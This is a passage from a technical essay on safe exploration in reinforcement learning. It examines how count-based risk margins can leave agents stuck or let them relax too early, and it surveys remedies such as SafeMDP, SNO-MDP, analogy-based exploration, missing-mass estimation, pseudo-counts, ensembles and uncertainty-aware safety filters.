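The visit counts are more informative. In a stuck agent, n(s) keeps rising while n(s,a) stays at zero for most actions, and the counts at the edge of the familiar region stop growing. The agent spends most of its time on one action or a short cycle of moves. In *The Irrational Machine*, Howard (2025) suggests recording the robot's recent positions and flagging any cycle of two or three squares that persists. A rise in the number of episodes that time out is another warning sign.

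These signs don't show whether the agent is wrong to hold back, since a robot with only a small area of safe ground would produce the same pattern. To investigate, a designer can repeat the safety test on the blocked actions with C set to zero. If an action passes, the margin was blocking it, and a lower C(n) would help. If it fails and the agent has tried it many times, the action is probably dangerous. If it fails and n(s,a) is zero, the result may come entirely from the prior, or partly from evidence about the squares beyond.

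### Better priors and looser limits

The most direct remedy is a better prior. Replacing the uninformative prior with the accurate one at a 1% limit cut the failure rate from 28% to 3% and produced a good route in every run. However, the designer needs a source for the knowledge in that prior. An accurate prior also removes accidental caution, so the designer may need to lower the risk limit at the same time, as Mitta and colleagues did.

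Raising the limit to 33% also kept the agents with the uninformative prior from getting stuck. From two squares away, an untried action then passes on the first visit, since its estimated risk plus the margin is 24% even at C = 0.95. But the higher limit also applies to actions the agent has tried many times, so it would permit one with a known risk of 30%. On the bridge, the reward also discouraged such actions, because falling in ended the episode without a reward. The robot restarted after every failure, and one that could not restart would have needed much more protection.

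A limit of 10% would have allowed untried actions two squares away after about 50 visits under the hyperbolic C(n), but Mitta and colleagues tried only 1% and 33% with this prior. A designer can calculate the smallest workable limit before the first run, because the estimated risk of an untried action depends only on the prior and the nearby hazards.

McCarthy and colleagues keep the limit but explore with an optimistic estimate of cost. Their method, ORAC, trains several cost estimators and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement from their average, which lowers the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions. It also puts more weight on cost when this optimistic estimate exceeds the limit, and less when it falls below. In the maze, ORAC found the long, safe path, but it no longer guarantees safety during learning. Brorholt and colleagues similarly gave up that guarantee by letting their agent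 explore outside its shield.

### Sampling at the edge of the safe region

Another approach keeps the same standard of evidence but sends the agent where new evidence would be most useful. SafeMDP, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, looks for "expanders", which are safe states where a good reading could prove more states safe. In the earlier example, with a threshold of 5 and a limit of 2 per metre, a safe state whose score could plausibly be as high as 9 is an expander if any state within 2 metres is still unclassified, because a reading of 9 would prove the unclassified state safe.

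SafeMDP takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain expander, a safe state where a reading could extend the safe region. It then takes a reading and recalculates the region. On one patch of Mars, it explored over 80% of the safely reachable area, while a version without expanders covered only a small part in the same number of iterations. That version also targeted uncertain states, but readings at many of them could not extend the safe region.

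Mapping the whole safe region can be wasteful if the agent's real task is to earn reward. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, present SNO-MDP, which first expands the safe region and then searches for reward inside it. They add a rule, ES², for stopping the expansion early. The agent computes the best policy under the assumptions that every state that might be safe is safe, that states outside the region already proven safe give the highest plausible reward, and that states inside it give the lowest. If that policy stays inside the proven region, the agent stops expanding it.

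Wachi and Sui tested this on a 40-by-30 grid of Martian terrain and scored each method against an agent that knew the terrain and rewards in advance.

| Method | Share of the informed agent's reward |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | 34% |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 49% |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 78% |
| SNO-MDP with the practical version of ES² | 81% |

None of the methods took an unsafe action in this test, so the extra exploration by SNO-MDP without early stopping reduced its reward and prevented no accidents. The practical version, which weights each uncertain state by the probability that it is safe, earned slightly more reward but has no guarantee of near-optimal reward.

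*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to continuous movement. The agent learns a model of its surroundings and considers only policies that stay within the cost limit under every version of the model it finds plausible. It first picks the one that would take it through the situations where the model is most uncertain. After a set number of episodes, it switches to pursuing reward. On two simple balancing tasks, ActSafe incurred no safety costs while learning, but ended with a lower reward than less cautious methods. In three camera-based tasks where rewards were rare, it did much better than an agent that pursued reward from the start.

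SafeMDP and SNO-MDP must start from states known to be safe, and ActSafe's theory requires initial policies known to be safe. For the camera-based tasks, As and colleagues instead let the agent collect 200,000 steps of data without penalising unsafe behaviour. These steps made up less than 5% of the total data, but outside a simulator they would need supervision or a protected area.

They also need the environment to be regular enough that a reading in one place gives information about another. RCRL doesn't assume this, so its robot would learn little about the squares beyond the safe region by going to the edge of it.

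### Learning from similar states

In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021) let an agent reuse what it has learned in similar situations. Their example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two tall buildings. The designer supplies a function that matches positions on one rope with positions on the other, and a bound on how much the outcomes can differ. The agent can then use data from the practice rope to narrow its intervals for the real one.

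Roderick and colleagues' algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), first plans an optimistic route to the goal. The agent takes this route if the algorithm can prove it is safe. Otherwise, the agent practises the safe actions most relevant to the unproven parts of the route, without exploring the rest of the map. They prove that, with high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action and eventually behaves almost as well as the best safe policy.

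In an island grid and a platform game, ASE entered no unsafe states. Three ordinary exploration methods, given the same analogies, entered an average of 85, 915 and 5,016 unsafe states on the grid and 83, 768 and 542 in the game. Adding ASE's safety restriction to two of these methods also kept them out of unsafe states, but they took many more poor actions before learning a good policy.

The guarantee requires a lot of prior knowledge. The agent starts with a safe set of states and actions and knows which actions are immediately dangerous. It also knows the minimum probability of any possible outcome, so after enough trials it can conclude that an outcome it has never seen is impossible. If that minimum is 1%, ruling out a single outcome with 95% confidence takes 299 safe trials, as in the earlier examples. Every action on the way back from a new state must also resemble something the agent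 can already practise safely. Roderick and colleagues point out that without this last condition, the agent could be stuck with a poor policy forever.

Pooling data from all squares and directions suits the bridge grid because the ice is equally slippery everywhere. With pooled data, a single 400-step episode on open ground would lower the robot's estimate for each kind of slip from 20% to about 1.2%. The estimated risk of moving next to a deadly square would also fall to about 1.2%, which is low enough for a 2% limit but not for a 1% limit. However, if the ice near the bridge were more slippery than elsewhere, pooling would make the robot confident in a wrong estimate.

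### When to avoid a region for good

Mitta and colleagues argue that the algorithm is working as intended when an agent with a very low risk limit leaves some actions untested. They treat the loop at square (13, 1) as a fault. The distinction is reasonable, but the safety test cannot capture it because it compares the estimated risk with the limit in both cases. Under a 1% limit, an agent with good evidence that an action's risk is 20% should keep avoiding that action. It has much less reason to do so if the 20% estimate comes only from an uninformative prior.

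An agent can still be right to avoid an action forever, even without knowing how risky it is, if the only way to learn is to risk the harm itself, as in the Heaven or Hell problem. In a more ordinary case, an agent might need about a hundred trials to find out whether an action's risk is 1% or 5%. If the risk is 5%, those trials would cause about five accidents, too many to justify finding a route that is two steps shorter.

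The ES² rule can be used to judge the possible benefit of exploring outside the proven region. If the agent would stay in that region even if everything outside it were as good as is plausible, it has no reason to explore further. But the rule doesn't account for the danger of exploring, so an attractive region can still be too dangerous to test.

Roderick and colleagues use the term "safe islands" for places that are safe to stand in but have no safe way out. They exclude these from the region their agent tries to learn, because an agent that entered one could be stuck there with little reward. The crater in SafeMDP's Mars test was such a place, because the rover could drive in but not climb out. SafeMDP avoided the crater but also left some safe ground near the rim unclassified for lack of data, which was a small loss compared with losing the rover.

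## How an agent can relax too early on rarely visited states

The opposite error is to allow an action before there is enough evidence about it. This can happen under RCRL because C(n) falls with every visit to a state, but evidence about an action comes only from taking it.

### An action that becomes allowed without a trial

Suppose an agent has visited a state 200 times and taken action A every time. It has never tried action B. Its prior for B is Beta(1, 99), which has the weight of 100 imaginary visits and puts the risk at 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.99 percentage points. The risk limit is 2%, and the designer has chosen

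C(n) = 0.9/(1 + n/10)

With this function, the margin multiplier simplifies to k = 3/√(1 + n(s)), so the agent compares 1% plus 0.99k percentage points with the limit.

| Visits to the state | C | k | Tested value for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 3.97% | Blocked |
| 3 | 0.69 | 1.50 | 2.49% | Blocked |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.99% | Allowed |
| 50 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 1.42% | Allowed |
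| 200 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 1.21% | Allowed |

B passes the safety test after only eight visits, so the agent can choose it. The agent may keep choosing A because A earns more reward, which is how the state could reach 200 visits with B still untried.

After 200 visits, the agent has still learned nothing about B, so its prior still gives a 13.5% chance that B's risk is above 2%. Allowing B is reasonable on average if the prior is right. But if B's true risk is 20%, the tested value is still 1.21%, and the agent will have its first accident on about the fifth attempt. An accident on the first attempt would raise the tested value to 2.3% and block B again, but this helps only if the agent survives the accident.

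### Counting trials of the action, and of what follows

If C depends on n(s,a) instead, B's tested value stays at 3.97% until a supervisor, simulator or other source provides the first trials.

Even then, B passes after seven safe trials, mostly because of the imaginary visits in the prior. An action with a 20% risk has a 21% chance of surviving seven trials without an accident. If C were held at 0.9, B would need 100 safe trials, and a 95% Clopper–Pearson bound, which ignores the prior, would require 149. Counting trials of the action ensures that the agent never accepts B untried, but a fast curve or a heavy prior can still let it accept B too soon.

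Trials of B may also reveal little about the places B leads to. Suppose B leads to an exposed square 5% of the time. After 200 trials of B, the agent has stood on that square only about ten times. This matters if the square could add enough risk to exceed the limit. A state that the agent reaches with probability w can add at most w to the risk, even if harm is certain there. If B's other dangers come to 1% and the limit is 2%, one percentage point remains. The exposed square could add up to five points, so the designer should count visits to it as well. A square that the agent reaches once in 500 moves could add at most 0.2 points. The designer can leave it out if all the squares left out could together add less than one point.

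### How long a rare state takes to learn

Suppose an agent meets some state once in every 10,000 steps and takes the same action there each time, without harm.

| Safe trials | Steps needed on average | Largest risk still plausible (95% bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80,000 | 31% |
| 60 | 600,000 | 4.9% |
| 149 | 1.49 million | 2% |
| 299 | 2.99 million | 1% |

The second row shows the most trials that the robot on the bridge grid could have completed in its longest runs. The robot would need about 3 million steps to reach the 299 trials that a 1% limit requires, or 15 million if it divided its visits evenly among five actions.

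A few visits without harm are therefore weak evidence that a state is safe. With the example C(n), the required confidence drops from 90% to 50% over the first eight visits, but eight visits without harm are still compatible with a 31% risk of harm.

Pooling visits across states gives a larger sample, but it can hide a single dangerous state. Suppose an agent has visited each of 1,000 rare states three times without an accident. Those 3,000 safe visits give a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the average risk. One of the states could still have a risk of 50%, because it would add only 0.05 percentage points to the average and would have a one-in-eight chance of causing no accident in three visits. The pooled bound can therefore be correct for the average but far too low for the state in which the agent has to act.

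In an extreme form of pooling, C falls with the total number of steps. After 10,000 steps, the multiplier in the example would be 0.03 everywhere, including in states the agent was entering for the first time. Pooling is safer when the designer has reason to think the states behave alike, as with the practice rope and the high rope in Roderick and colleagues' work.

### Next states the agent has never observed

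An action can also lead to a state the agent has never seen it reach. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that a Clopper–Pearson interval can't prove that a transition is absent, however many trials have passed without it. The interval's upper end keeps falling but never reaches zero, and it is still about 0.0003% after a million trials.

Such a small probability hardly matters for a risk measured over two steps, but it matters a great deal over an unlimited future. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of a coin tossed until it lands heads. The chance of eventually getting heads is 100% if heads has any probability and zero otherwise, and you can't tell which from any finite run of tails. Similarly, a robot that stays beside a deadly square forever is certain to slip into it eventually if a slip is possible, and safe if it isn't.

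Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, turn this into an impossibility theorem. They ask whether samples can establish that a given policy is certain to reach its target. The proof they look for is a function that gives every state a number, such that the number falls on average at each step until the agent arrives. In their three-state example, the only transition into the target has a small probability ε. Until that transition occurs, the data look exactly like data from an environment where the target is unreachable. If the agent starts next to the target, observing the transition with probability 1 − δ takes at least

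log δ / log(1 − ε)

samples. With δ at 5%, this is 299 samples for an ε of 1% and 29,956 for an ε of 0.01%. Since ε could be smaller still, no sample size that depends only on the numbers of states and actions and on δ is always enough. Checking a proposed function is no easier than finding one.

An RCRL agent faces a simpler version of the problem if its prior omits a possible outcome. If the ice on the bridge grid could also collapse, an agent whose prior had no entry for collapse would assign it a probability of exactly zero from the start, with no uncertainty to add to the margin.

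### Assuming a minimum transition probability

The usual way around the impossibility is to assume, as Roderick and colleagues do, that every possible transition has a probability of at least some known value, p_min. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) gives an algorithm that needs no other knowledge of the transitions. It often produced reasonably precise results within minutes, while earlier methods with comparable guarantees would have run for longer than the age of the universe on systems with a handful of states.

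To decide when an agent has seen every outcome of an action, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute a lower bound on the probability of each outcome observed so far. Once these bounds add up to more than 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is less than p_min, which is too small for another outcome. On the bridge grid, where the intended move has a probability of 96% and each of four slips has a probability of 1%, this test would require roughly 19,000 trials per action at 95% confidence with a p_min of 1%. A cruder argument reduces this to 757 trials at the same confidence. At most 100 outcomes can have a probability of 1% or more, and each remains unseen after n trials with probability at most 0.99^n. By the union bound, the probability that any of them remains unseen is at most 100 × 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at n = 757.

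The assumption lets the designer treat a transition as impossible once its probability is known to be at most 1%, and so work out which states have no path to harm. Akshay and colleagues prove that it also allows their certificates to be learned from a finite number of samples. But if p_min is too high, the conclusion can easily be false. When the designer assumes 1% and a deadly transition has a probability of 0.1%, the agent has a 47% chance of never seeing it in 757 trials and then treating it as impossible.

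*PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (2022) adopts the assumption on the grounds that it is light and realistic compared with knowing every possible transition in advance. Kueffner and colleagues mention the counterargument that, for things like error rates, it is easy to list what can go wrong but hard to say how small a probability might be. The counterargument seems stronger for safe exploration, because nobody has measured the probabilities of the rare failures that matter most.

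### Estimating how much remains unseen

An agent can estimate the total probability of unseen outcomes, which statisticians call the missing mass, instead of ruling those outcomes out. The standard estimate, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing proposed in 1953, is the number of outcomes seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. It works because an observation picked at random from the sample would have been new to the rest of the sample exactly when its outcome occurred once.

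Suppose the robot has moved up from a square 200 times and two of the outcomes occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is that the next move has a 1% chance of ending somewhere new. This is a useful warning, but it is imprecise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case average squared error is about 0.61/n. With 200 observations, the typical error can be as large as 5.5 percentage points, and reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 610,000 observations. The absolute error shrinks to zero as observations accumulate, but the relative error is what matters when the unseen outcomes are rare and deadly. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator is certain to become accurate relative to the missing mass, which is the total probability of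 the unseen outcomes.

The method also assumes independent observations, which holds for repeated outcomes of one action in one state but not for the states along an agent's path. Skorski (2020), in *Missing Mass in Markov Chains*, finds that the usual proofs do not carry over to such paths. *Just Wing It* (2024) shows that the estimate can fail badly when a process tends to stay in the same state. Suppose an agent stays in its current state with probability 99% and otherwise jumps to one of 100,000 states at random. After 10,000 steps it has seen about 100 states, so the missing mass is 99.9%. But it usually stays in each state for many steps, so only about one state appears exactly once, and the Good–Turing estimate is 0.01%. *Just Wing It* also develops an estimator that does converge for such processes.

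An agent that restarts can avoid most of this difficulty by counting episodes instead of steps. As long as its policy stays the same, the episodes are independent. The agent can then estimate how many new states the next episode will contain by dividing the number of states that appeared in exactly one episode by the number of episodes. With 25 such states in 500 episodes, it should expect about one new state every 20 episodes.

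An agent can relax too early on states it has visited a few times as well as on states it has never visited. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing idea to this case by estimating how much of a system's future use will fall in states with too little data, and it connects the threshold for too little data to a rule for abstaining. For a cautious agent, that threshold could be the number of trials the risk limit requires. The estimate would then measure how often the agent will act on too little data, but not how dangerous those states are.

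### Abstaining when an input is too unfamiliar

Visit counts help little when an agent rarely meets the same situation twice. Liaw and Plaut, in *Learning When Not to Learn*, measure unfamiliarity by distance instead. At each step their agent receives an input, a point in n-dimensional space, and either commits to running an existing policy or abstains. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Abstaining always earns zero and doesn't reveal what committing would have earned. The policy is known to do well at the origin, the most familiar input, and the reward for committing can change by at most L per unit of distance.

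Liaw and Plaut measure performance by regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with making the better choice every time. An algorithm succeeds if its average regret per step tends to zero.

Some caution is provably necessary. If the inputs are so spread out that their average distance from the origin is infinite, there is a reward function for which any algorithm that always commits on the first step has infinite expected regret. This function is 1 minus L times the distance, so the first step alone has infinite expected loss. Many standard algorithms make this mistake by trying every option once at the start.

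The second theorem shows that caution isn't always enough. Suppose that over T steps every input lies at distance T, and that committing either always earns 1 or always earns 1 − LT, but the agent cannot tell which. It could lose 1 on every step if it never commits, or about LT in a single step if it commits even once. Either way, the expected regret grows in proportion to T.

Their algorithm therefore commits only within a trusted region, a ball around the origin with radius ln T. It divides the region into cubes, or bins, with sides of length w = T^(−1/(n+2)), and keeps the average reward μ̂ from its k commitments in each bin. Outside the region it always abstains. Inside, it abstains only if

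μ̂ + γ(k) + L√n·w < 0

where γ(k) is a confidence radius that shrinks as 1/√k, and the last term allows for variation within the bin. In other words, it keeps committing until even a favourable reading of the data says that committing does harm.

With one-dimensional inputs and 500,000 steps, the trusted region runs from −13.1 to 13.1 and contains about 2,100 bins. If committing in a bin loses 2 points on average and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the agent typically commits there about 27 times before it stops.

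The expected regret is at most of the order of

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · ν̄(ln T)

where σ measures the noise and ν̄(ln T) is the chance that an input falls outside the trusted region. The first term is the cost of learning inside the region, and the second is the cost of abstaining outside it. For any fixed distribution of inputs, both grow more slowly than T. The guarantee concerns the very long run, however. With one dimension and constants of 1, the first term is still larger than T after 500,000 steps and falls below it only after about 24 million. With more dimensions, the exponent is closer to 1 and progress is slower still.

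Liaw and Plaut simulated inputs from a normal distribution and from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values much more often. The reward for committing was either 1 everywhere or 1 − |x|, which is positive only within one unit of the origin. A standard algorithm, Lipschitz UCB1, did well in three of the four combinations but failed badly with Cauchy inputs and the reward 1 − |x|, because it explored far from the origin. The cautious algorithm did well in all four. About 5% of Cauchy inputs fall outside a region of radius 13.1, so the cautious algorithm has to keep abstaining on those.

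### Optimism inside the region, pessimism in RCRL

Inside the trusted region, Liaw and Plaut's agent commits in a bin with no data, where γ is infinite, and more data can only lead it to stop committing there. By contrast, an RCRL agent adds its uncertainty to the estimated risk, so it is more cautious about actions with little data and usually allows more as it gathers data.

Optimism carries limited risk there because the reward can't fall faster than L per unit of distance. With L at 1, a commitment inside a region of radius 13.1 can lose at most about 13 points. A deadly square next to a safe one breaks this assumption. If one narrow bin near the origin contained a cliff, the agent would commit there on its first visit. The agent also needs to know L, the noise level and the number of steps, and it needs independent inputs and an always-safe option to abstain, which a robot sliding on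 ice doesn't have.

Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no single error in their model is irreparable, since any finite loss becomes negligible over a long enough run. They suggest that future work could consider traps, which an agent can never escape. They also point out that their algorithm, unlike SafeMDP, doesn't use good results in one bin to expand the region around it.

### Repairs to the rule

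A floor under C(n) stops the margin from vanishing, but the floor has to be high enough. In the example with action B, a floor of 0.5 would make no difference, because B passes when C(n) is 0.5. A floor of 0.8 would keep B's tested value at 2.98% until real trials lowered it.

Combining the floor with n(s,a) stops visits to A from counting as evidence about B. A designer who doesn't trust the prior can add a one-sided bound based only on real trials. For example, the agent could keep C at its starting value until the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on an action's risk falls below 10%, which takes 29 trials without an accident. An action with a true risk of 20% would have a 0.2% chance of passing all 29, compared with 21% for the seven trials above. An action with a 5% risk would have a 23% chance, so this condition screens out the worst actions and leaves the rest to the ordinary test.

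### Reporting accidents by visit count

An overall accident rate can conceal early relaxation because most decisions take place in familiar states. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 decisions and has 40 accidents, a rate of 0.04%. Sorting the decisions by how often the agent had already taken the action in that state might give these invented figures:

| Earlier trials of the action | Decisions | Accidents | Rate |
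|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 500 | 30 | 6% |
| 10–99 | 4,500 | 5 | 0.11% |
| 100 or more | 95,000 | 5 | 0.005% |

With a 2% limit, the overall rate looks excellent, but the rate is three times the limit whenever the agent tries something new. Mitta and colleagues report only total failures for each setting, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened on the bridge.

The report should also include n(s). Accidents at a high n(s) and a low n(s,a) suggest that visits to the state relaxed the test before the agent had tried the action many times. Accidents at a high n(s,a) are more likely to mean that the limit permits the risk, as it did for the agents with the accurate prior on the bridge. Each band needs enough decisions, since 50 decisions without an accident rule out only accident rates above about 6%.

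### Planting rare hazards

Ordinary test runs may never reach the rare states, so a designer can plant a hazard and control how much data the agent has about it. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) does this on a grid of 100 by 120 cells, where a car has to reach a goal. A belt of hazardous cells, twelve rows deep, lies across the direct route. Each hazardous cell has a 1.2% chance of causing a crash, so the chance of a crash while crossing the belt is 13.5%. The direct route takes 91 steps and the shortest safe detour takes 136. The direct route has a slightly higher average return, 169.4 against 164, so maximizing average return alone favors it.

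The agents had 10,000 observations of the safe cells but between 1 and 400 of the hazard. One agent combined a point estimate of the crash probability with a risk-averse rule that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. It drove through the hazard belt with up to 67 observations and in 73% of runs with 90, and it reliably took the detour only with 167 or more. At a crash rate of 1.2%, 67 observations contain 0.8 crashes on average and 167 contain two, so the smaller samples often contained no crashes for the rule to weight. A second agent used the same rule but considered a set of crash probabilities compatible with the data, and it was safe at every sample size, even with a single observation.

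The same design would suit C(n). A designer could plant a hazard behind an untried action, give the agent hundreds of visits to the state, and compare curves while keeping the prior and the risk limit the same. A matching run with a harmless belt that is observed just as rarely would show how much reward the agent loses through the extra caution. It takes 59 runs without a crash to show with 95% confidence that an agent crashes in fewer than 5% of runs.

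## Large and changing environments, where plain counts fail

A visit count is useful only if the agent keeps returning to the same states, and a robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice. Even simple sensors cause this problem. In LunarLander, a practice task about landing a small spacecraft, the state consists of six continuous quantities, such as height and tilt, and two flags for whether each leg touches the ground. Dividing each continuous quantity into ten ranges would give four million states and, with four engine commands, 16 million state-action pairs. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained a successful agent in 210,000 steps, or about one visit for every 76 pairs.

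An RCRL agent would learn very little under these conditions. C(n) would stay close to its starting value because n(s) would be 0 or 1 nearly everywhere, and the estimated risks would stay at their priors where n(s,a) is zero. Coarser ranges would raise the counts, but a range wide enough to collect hundreds of visits might include both a gentle landing and a crash.

*Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) explains that count-based bounds suit small state spaces, while large continuous ones usually need a model that generalises. The common substitutes for counts all treat a visit to one state as a partial visit to similar states. They differ in how they measure similarity, and only some come with a proof.

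### Counting visits to nearby states

In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) replace the visit count with a weighted count of nearby readings. As in SafeMDP, the agent takes noisy readings of a safety score. It estimates the score at a state by averaging the readings, each weighted by a function of its distance from that state, called a kernel. The simplest kernel gives a weight of 1 to readings within a distance λ and 0 to all others, so the weighted count is n, the number of readings within that distance.

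The error of the estimate is then at most

β = Lλ + σ × (√(1+n) / n) × √(2 ln(2S√(1+n)/δ))

where σ measures the noise, S is the number of states, and L is the most the score can change per unit of distance. If n is zero, β is infinite. The bound holds for every state and at every time with probability at least 1 − δ. The designer has to know L in advance.

Murali and colleagues tested the method on a 400-state grid with λ = 1, L = 0.08, σ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05. With those values, the formula gives these widths:

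| Readings nearby | Part due to noise | Part due to distance | Total width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | Infinite |
| 1 | 0.253 | 0.08 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 0.08 | 0.142 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.08 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.08 | 0.086 |

The part due to noise shrinks with experience, although its multiplier, the last square root in the formula, rises slightly from 4.5 to 5.1. The part due to distance never shrinks, because the readings come from neighbouring states whose scores may differ. A smaller λ would reduce it but also leave fewer readings to average.

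In a test on Martian terrain, the rover had to avoid slopes steeper than 29 degrees. Because of the permanent margin of 0.08 on the slope's gradient, it could never certify the middle of a broad, even slope of 26 degrees as safe, however many readings it took there.

An infinite width prevents the early relaxation that n(s) allows in RCRL, because visits elsewhere can't make an unexplored region look safe. As in SafeMDP, the agent can still certify unvisited states close to safe ones if the score changes no faster than L.

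On the synthetic grid, the method earned about as much reward as Wachi and Sui's SNO-MDP, and neither had a safety violation. On a 40-by-40 Mars grid, it finished exploring in 0.79 seconds with no violations, while SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and had one. Murali and colleagues also report that it certified 1,979 safe states, compared with 674 for SNO-MDP. The 1,979 can't be a count of different cells, because the grid has only 1,600 and a sixth of them are unsafe. The method takes less computing time than SNO-MDP but needs more readings, which is a disadvantage for a rover that has to drive to each one.

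The method also requires deterministic transitions and a finite set of states, so it doesn't extend to slippery ground or camera images.

### Gaussian process variance

SafeMDP and SNO-MDP use Gaussian processes, which treat the scores at nearby places as correlated. Suppose the score has a prior variance of 1, the noise also has a variance of 1, and the agent takes n readings in one spot. The remaining variance there is 1/(n+1), just as if the agent had started with one imaginary reading. At another spot, whose score has a correlation of ρ with the first, the variance is

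1 − ρ² × n/(n+1)

With ρ = 0.61, even unlimited readings at the first spot leave a variance of 0.63 at the second, so the standard deviation falls by only about a fifth. The variance therefore acts like a visit count whose effect fades with distance. Like a count, it depends on where the agent took readings, not on the values it measured.

Researchers have proved confidence bounds for these estimates that hold if the true score is as smooth as the chosen correlations imply. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of readings, so ten times as many readings require about a thousand times as much.

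### Pseudo-counts

A density model assigns a probability to each image, based on the images the agent has already seen. Suppose it gives an image a probability of ρ, which rises to ρ′ after the model trains on that image once more. If these probabilities came from real counts, with N sightings among n observations, they would equal N/n and (N+1)/(n+1). Solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

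If the probability rises from 2% to 2.97%, the pseudo-count is 2. But if the model learns slowly and the probability rises only to 2.01%, the pseudo-count is 196, even though the agent has seen no more than in the first case. Under the hyperbolic C(n), the higher count would lower the required confidence from 93% to 32%.

*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes a second way to estimate pseudo-counts. Each time the agent meets a state, it draws +1 or −1 at random and trains several networks to predict the draw. After n visits, the best prediction is the average of the n draws, and the expected square of that average is 1/n. If the squared predictions average 0.04, the pseudo-count is therefore 1/0.04, or 25. This method can also fail, because networks that happen to output values near zero for an unfamiliar image would give that image a very large count.

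Researchers developed pseudo-counts mainly to encourage exploration, where a count that is too high makes the agent miss a discovery. In a safety test that relaxes with the count, the same error could cause an accident.

### Disagreement among networks

An ensemble is a group of neural networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to agree on situations that resemble the training data and differ on others, so the variance of the predictions can indicate how unfamiliar a situation is. Ensembles are the most widely used of these substitutes for visit counts because they work with images. However, *UNIQ* (2026) points out that the scale of the variance depends on the task, so a threshold that suits one robot may be useless for another.

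The networks' agreement can also be misleading. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) notes that networks that learn values from shared targets become similar, so it uses a count-based estimate, which falls roughly as 1/n(s,a).

| Substitute | What it assumes | Proved error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel count | A known limit on how fast the score changes, a finite list of states, known moves | Yes |
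| Gaussian process variance | A score as smooth as the chosen correlations imply | Yes |
| Pseudo-count | A density model that learns at the right speed | No |
| Ensemble disagreement | Networks that differ on unfamiliar inputs | No |

The two substitutes that can handle images are thus heuristics.

### A small car that raises its own speed limit

*RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) used ensemble disagreement to train a real one-tenth-scale car to drive fast over rough ground. The car starts with a low speed limit and raises it as it learns.

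Each of RACER's critics is a network that predicts a distribution over an action's possible future rewards. The method pools these distributions and rates the action by its conditional value at risk, the average over the worst results. Suppose four critics predict a reward of 10 with certainty, while a fifth predicts equal chances of 10 and a crash worth 0. The pooled distribution has a 10% chance of a crash. Its mean is 9, but the average of its worst tenth is 0, so one critic's prediction is enough to give the action a low rating.

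At each training step, RACER moves the speed limit in whichever direction improves the same rating, so the limit rises only while the critics predict good results near it. RACER therefore relaxes because its predictions improve, whereas C(n) falls with every visit, good or bad. RACER's degree of risk aversion stays fixed.

| | Standard learner | RACER |
|---|---|---|
| Final speed | 2.92 m/s | 3.32 m/s |
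| Failures during training | 4 | 2 |
| Failures above 2 m/s | 2 | 0 |

Six failures are very few. If the two methods were equally prone to crashing, chance alone would split them this favourably for RACER about a third of the time. The simulations provide better evidence. Over 250,000 steps on flat ground, RACER rolled the car over 69 times on average, against 287 for the standard learner, and ended up faster. RACER had 122 rollovers without the ensemble and the related training for uncertainty, and 108 without the moving speed limit.

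Stachowicz and Levine say they aim to reduce failures, not to provide a true safety constraint. Their method also requires the designer to know which range of actions is cautious. Driving slowly is an obvious choice for a car, but a robot on ice may have no equivalent.

Later methods add a fallback to the same kind of uncertainty estimate. Wendl and colleagues' race car switches to a known safe policy when its learned model is too uncertain. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) also uses disagreement among critics to detect unfamiliar conditions.

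### Testing whether these signals flag the unfamiliar

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested ensemble disagreement on camera-equipped robots in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. Their robot learns a model that predicts what will happen next, and disagreement within the ensemble measures how uncertain each prediction is. A filter treats highly uncertain predictions as failures and overrides any action that would lead to one.

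In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Ignores the model's uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Plain variance among the networks | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Disagreement with ordinary randomness removed | 72% | 20% | 8% |

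The filter that used plain variance had the fewest failures, but the robot often didn't finish because the filter treated ordinary randomness as a lack of knowledge. Excluding that randomness from the measure kept most of the safety and let the robot finish more often. The researchers then replayed 50 sequences of Jenga moves that had toppled the tower, using a real robot arm. The better filter prevented more collapses than one that ignored uncertainty.

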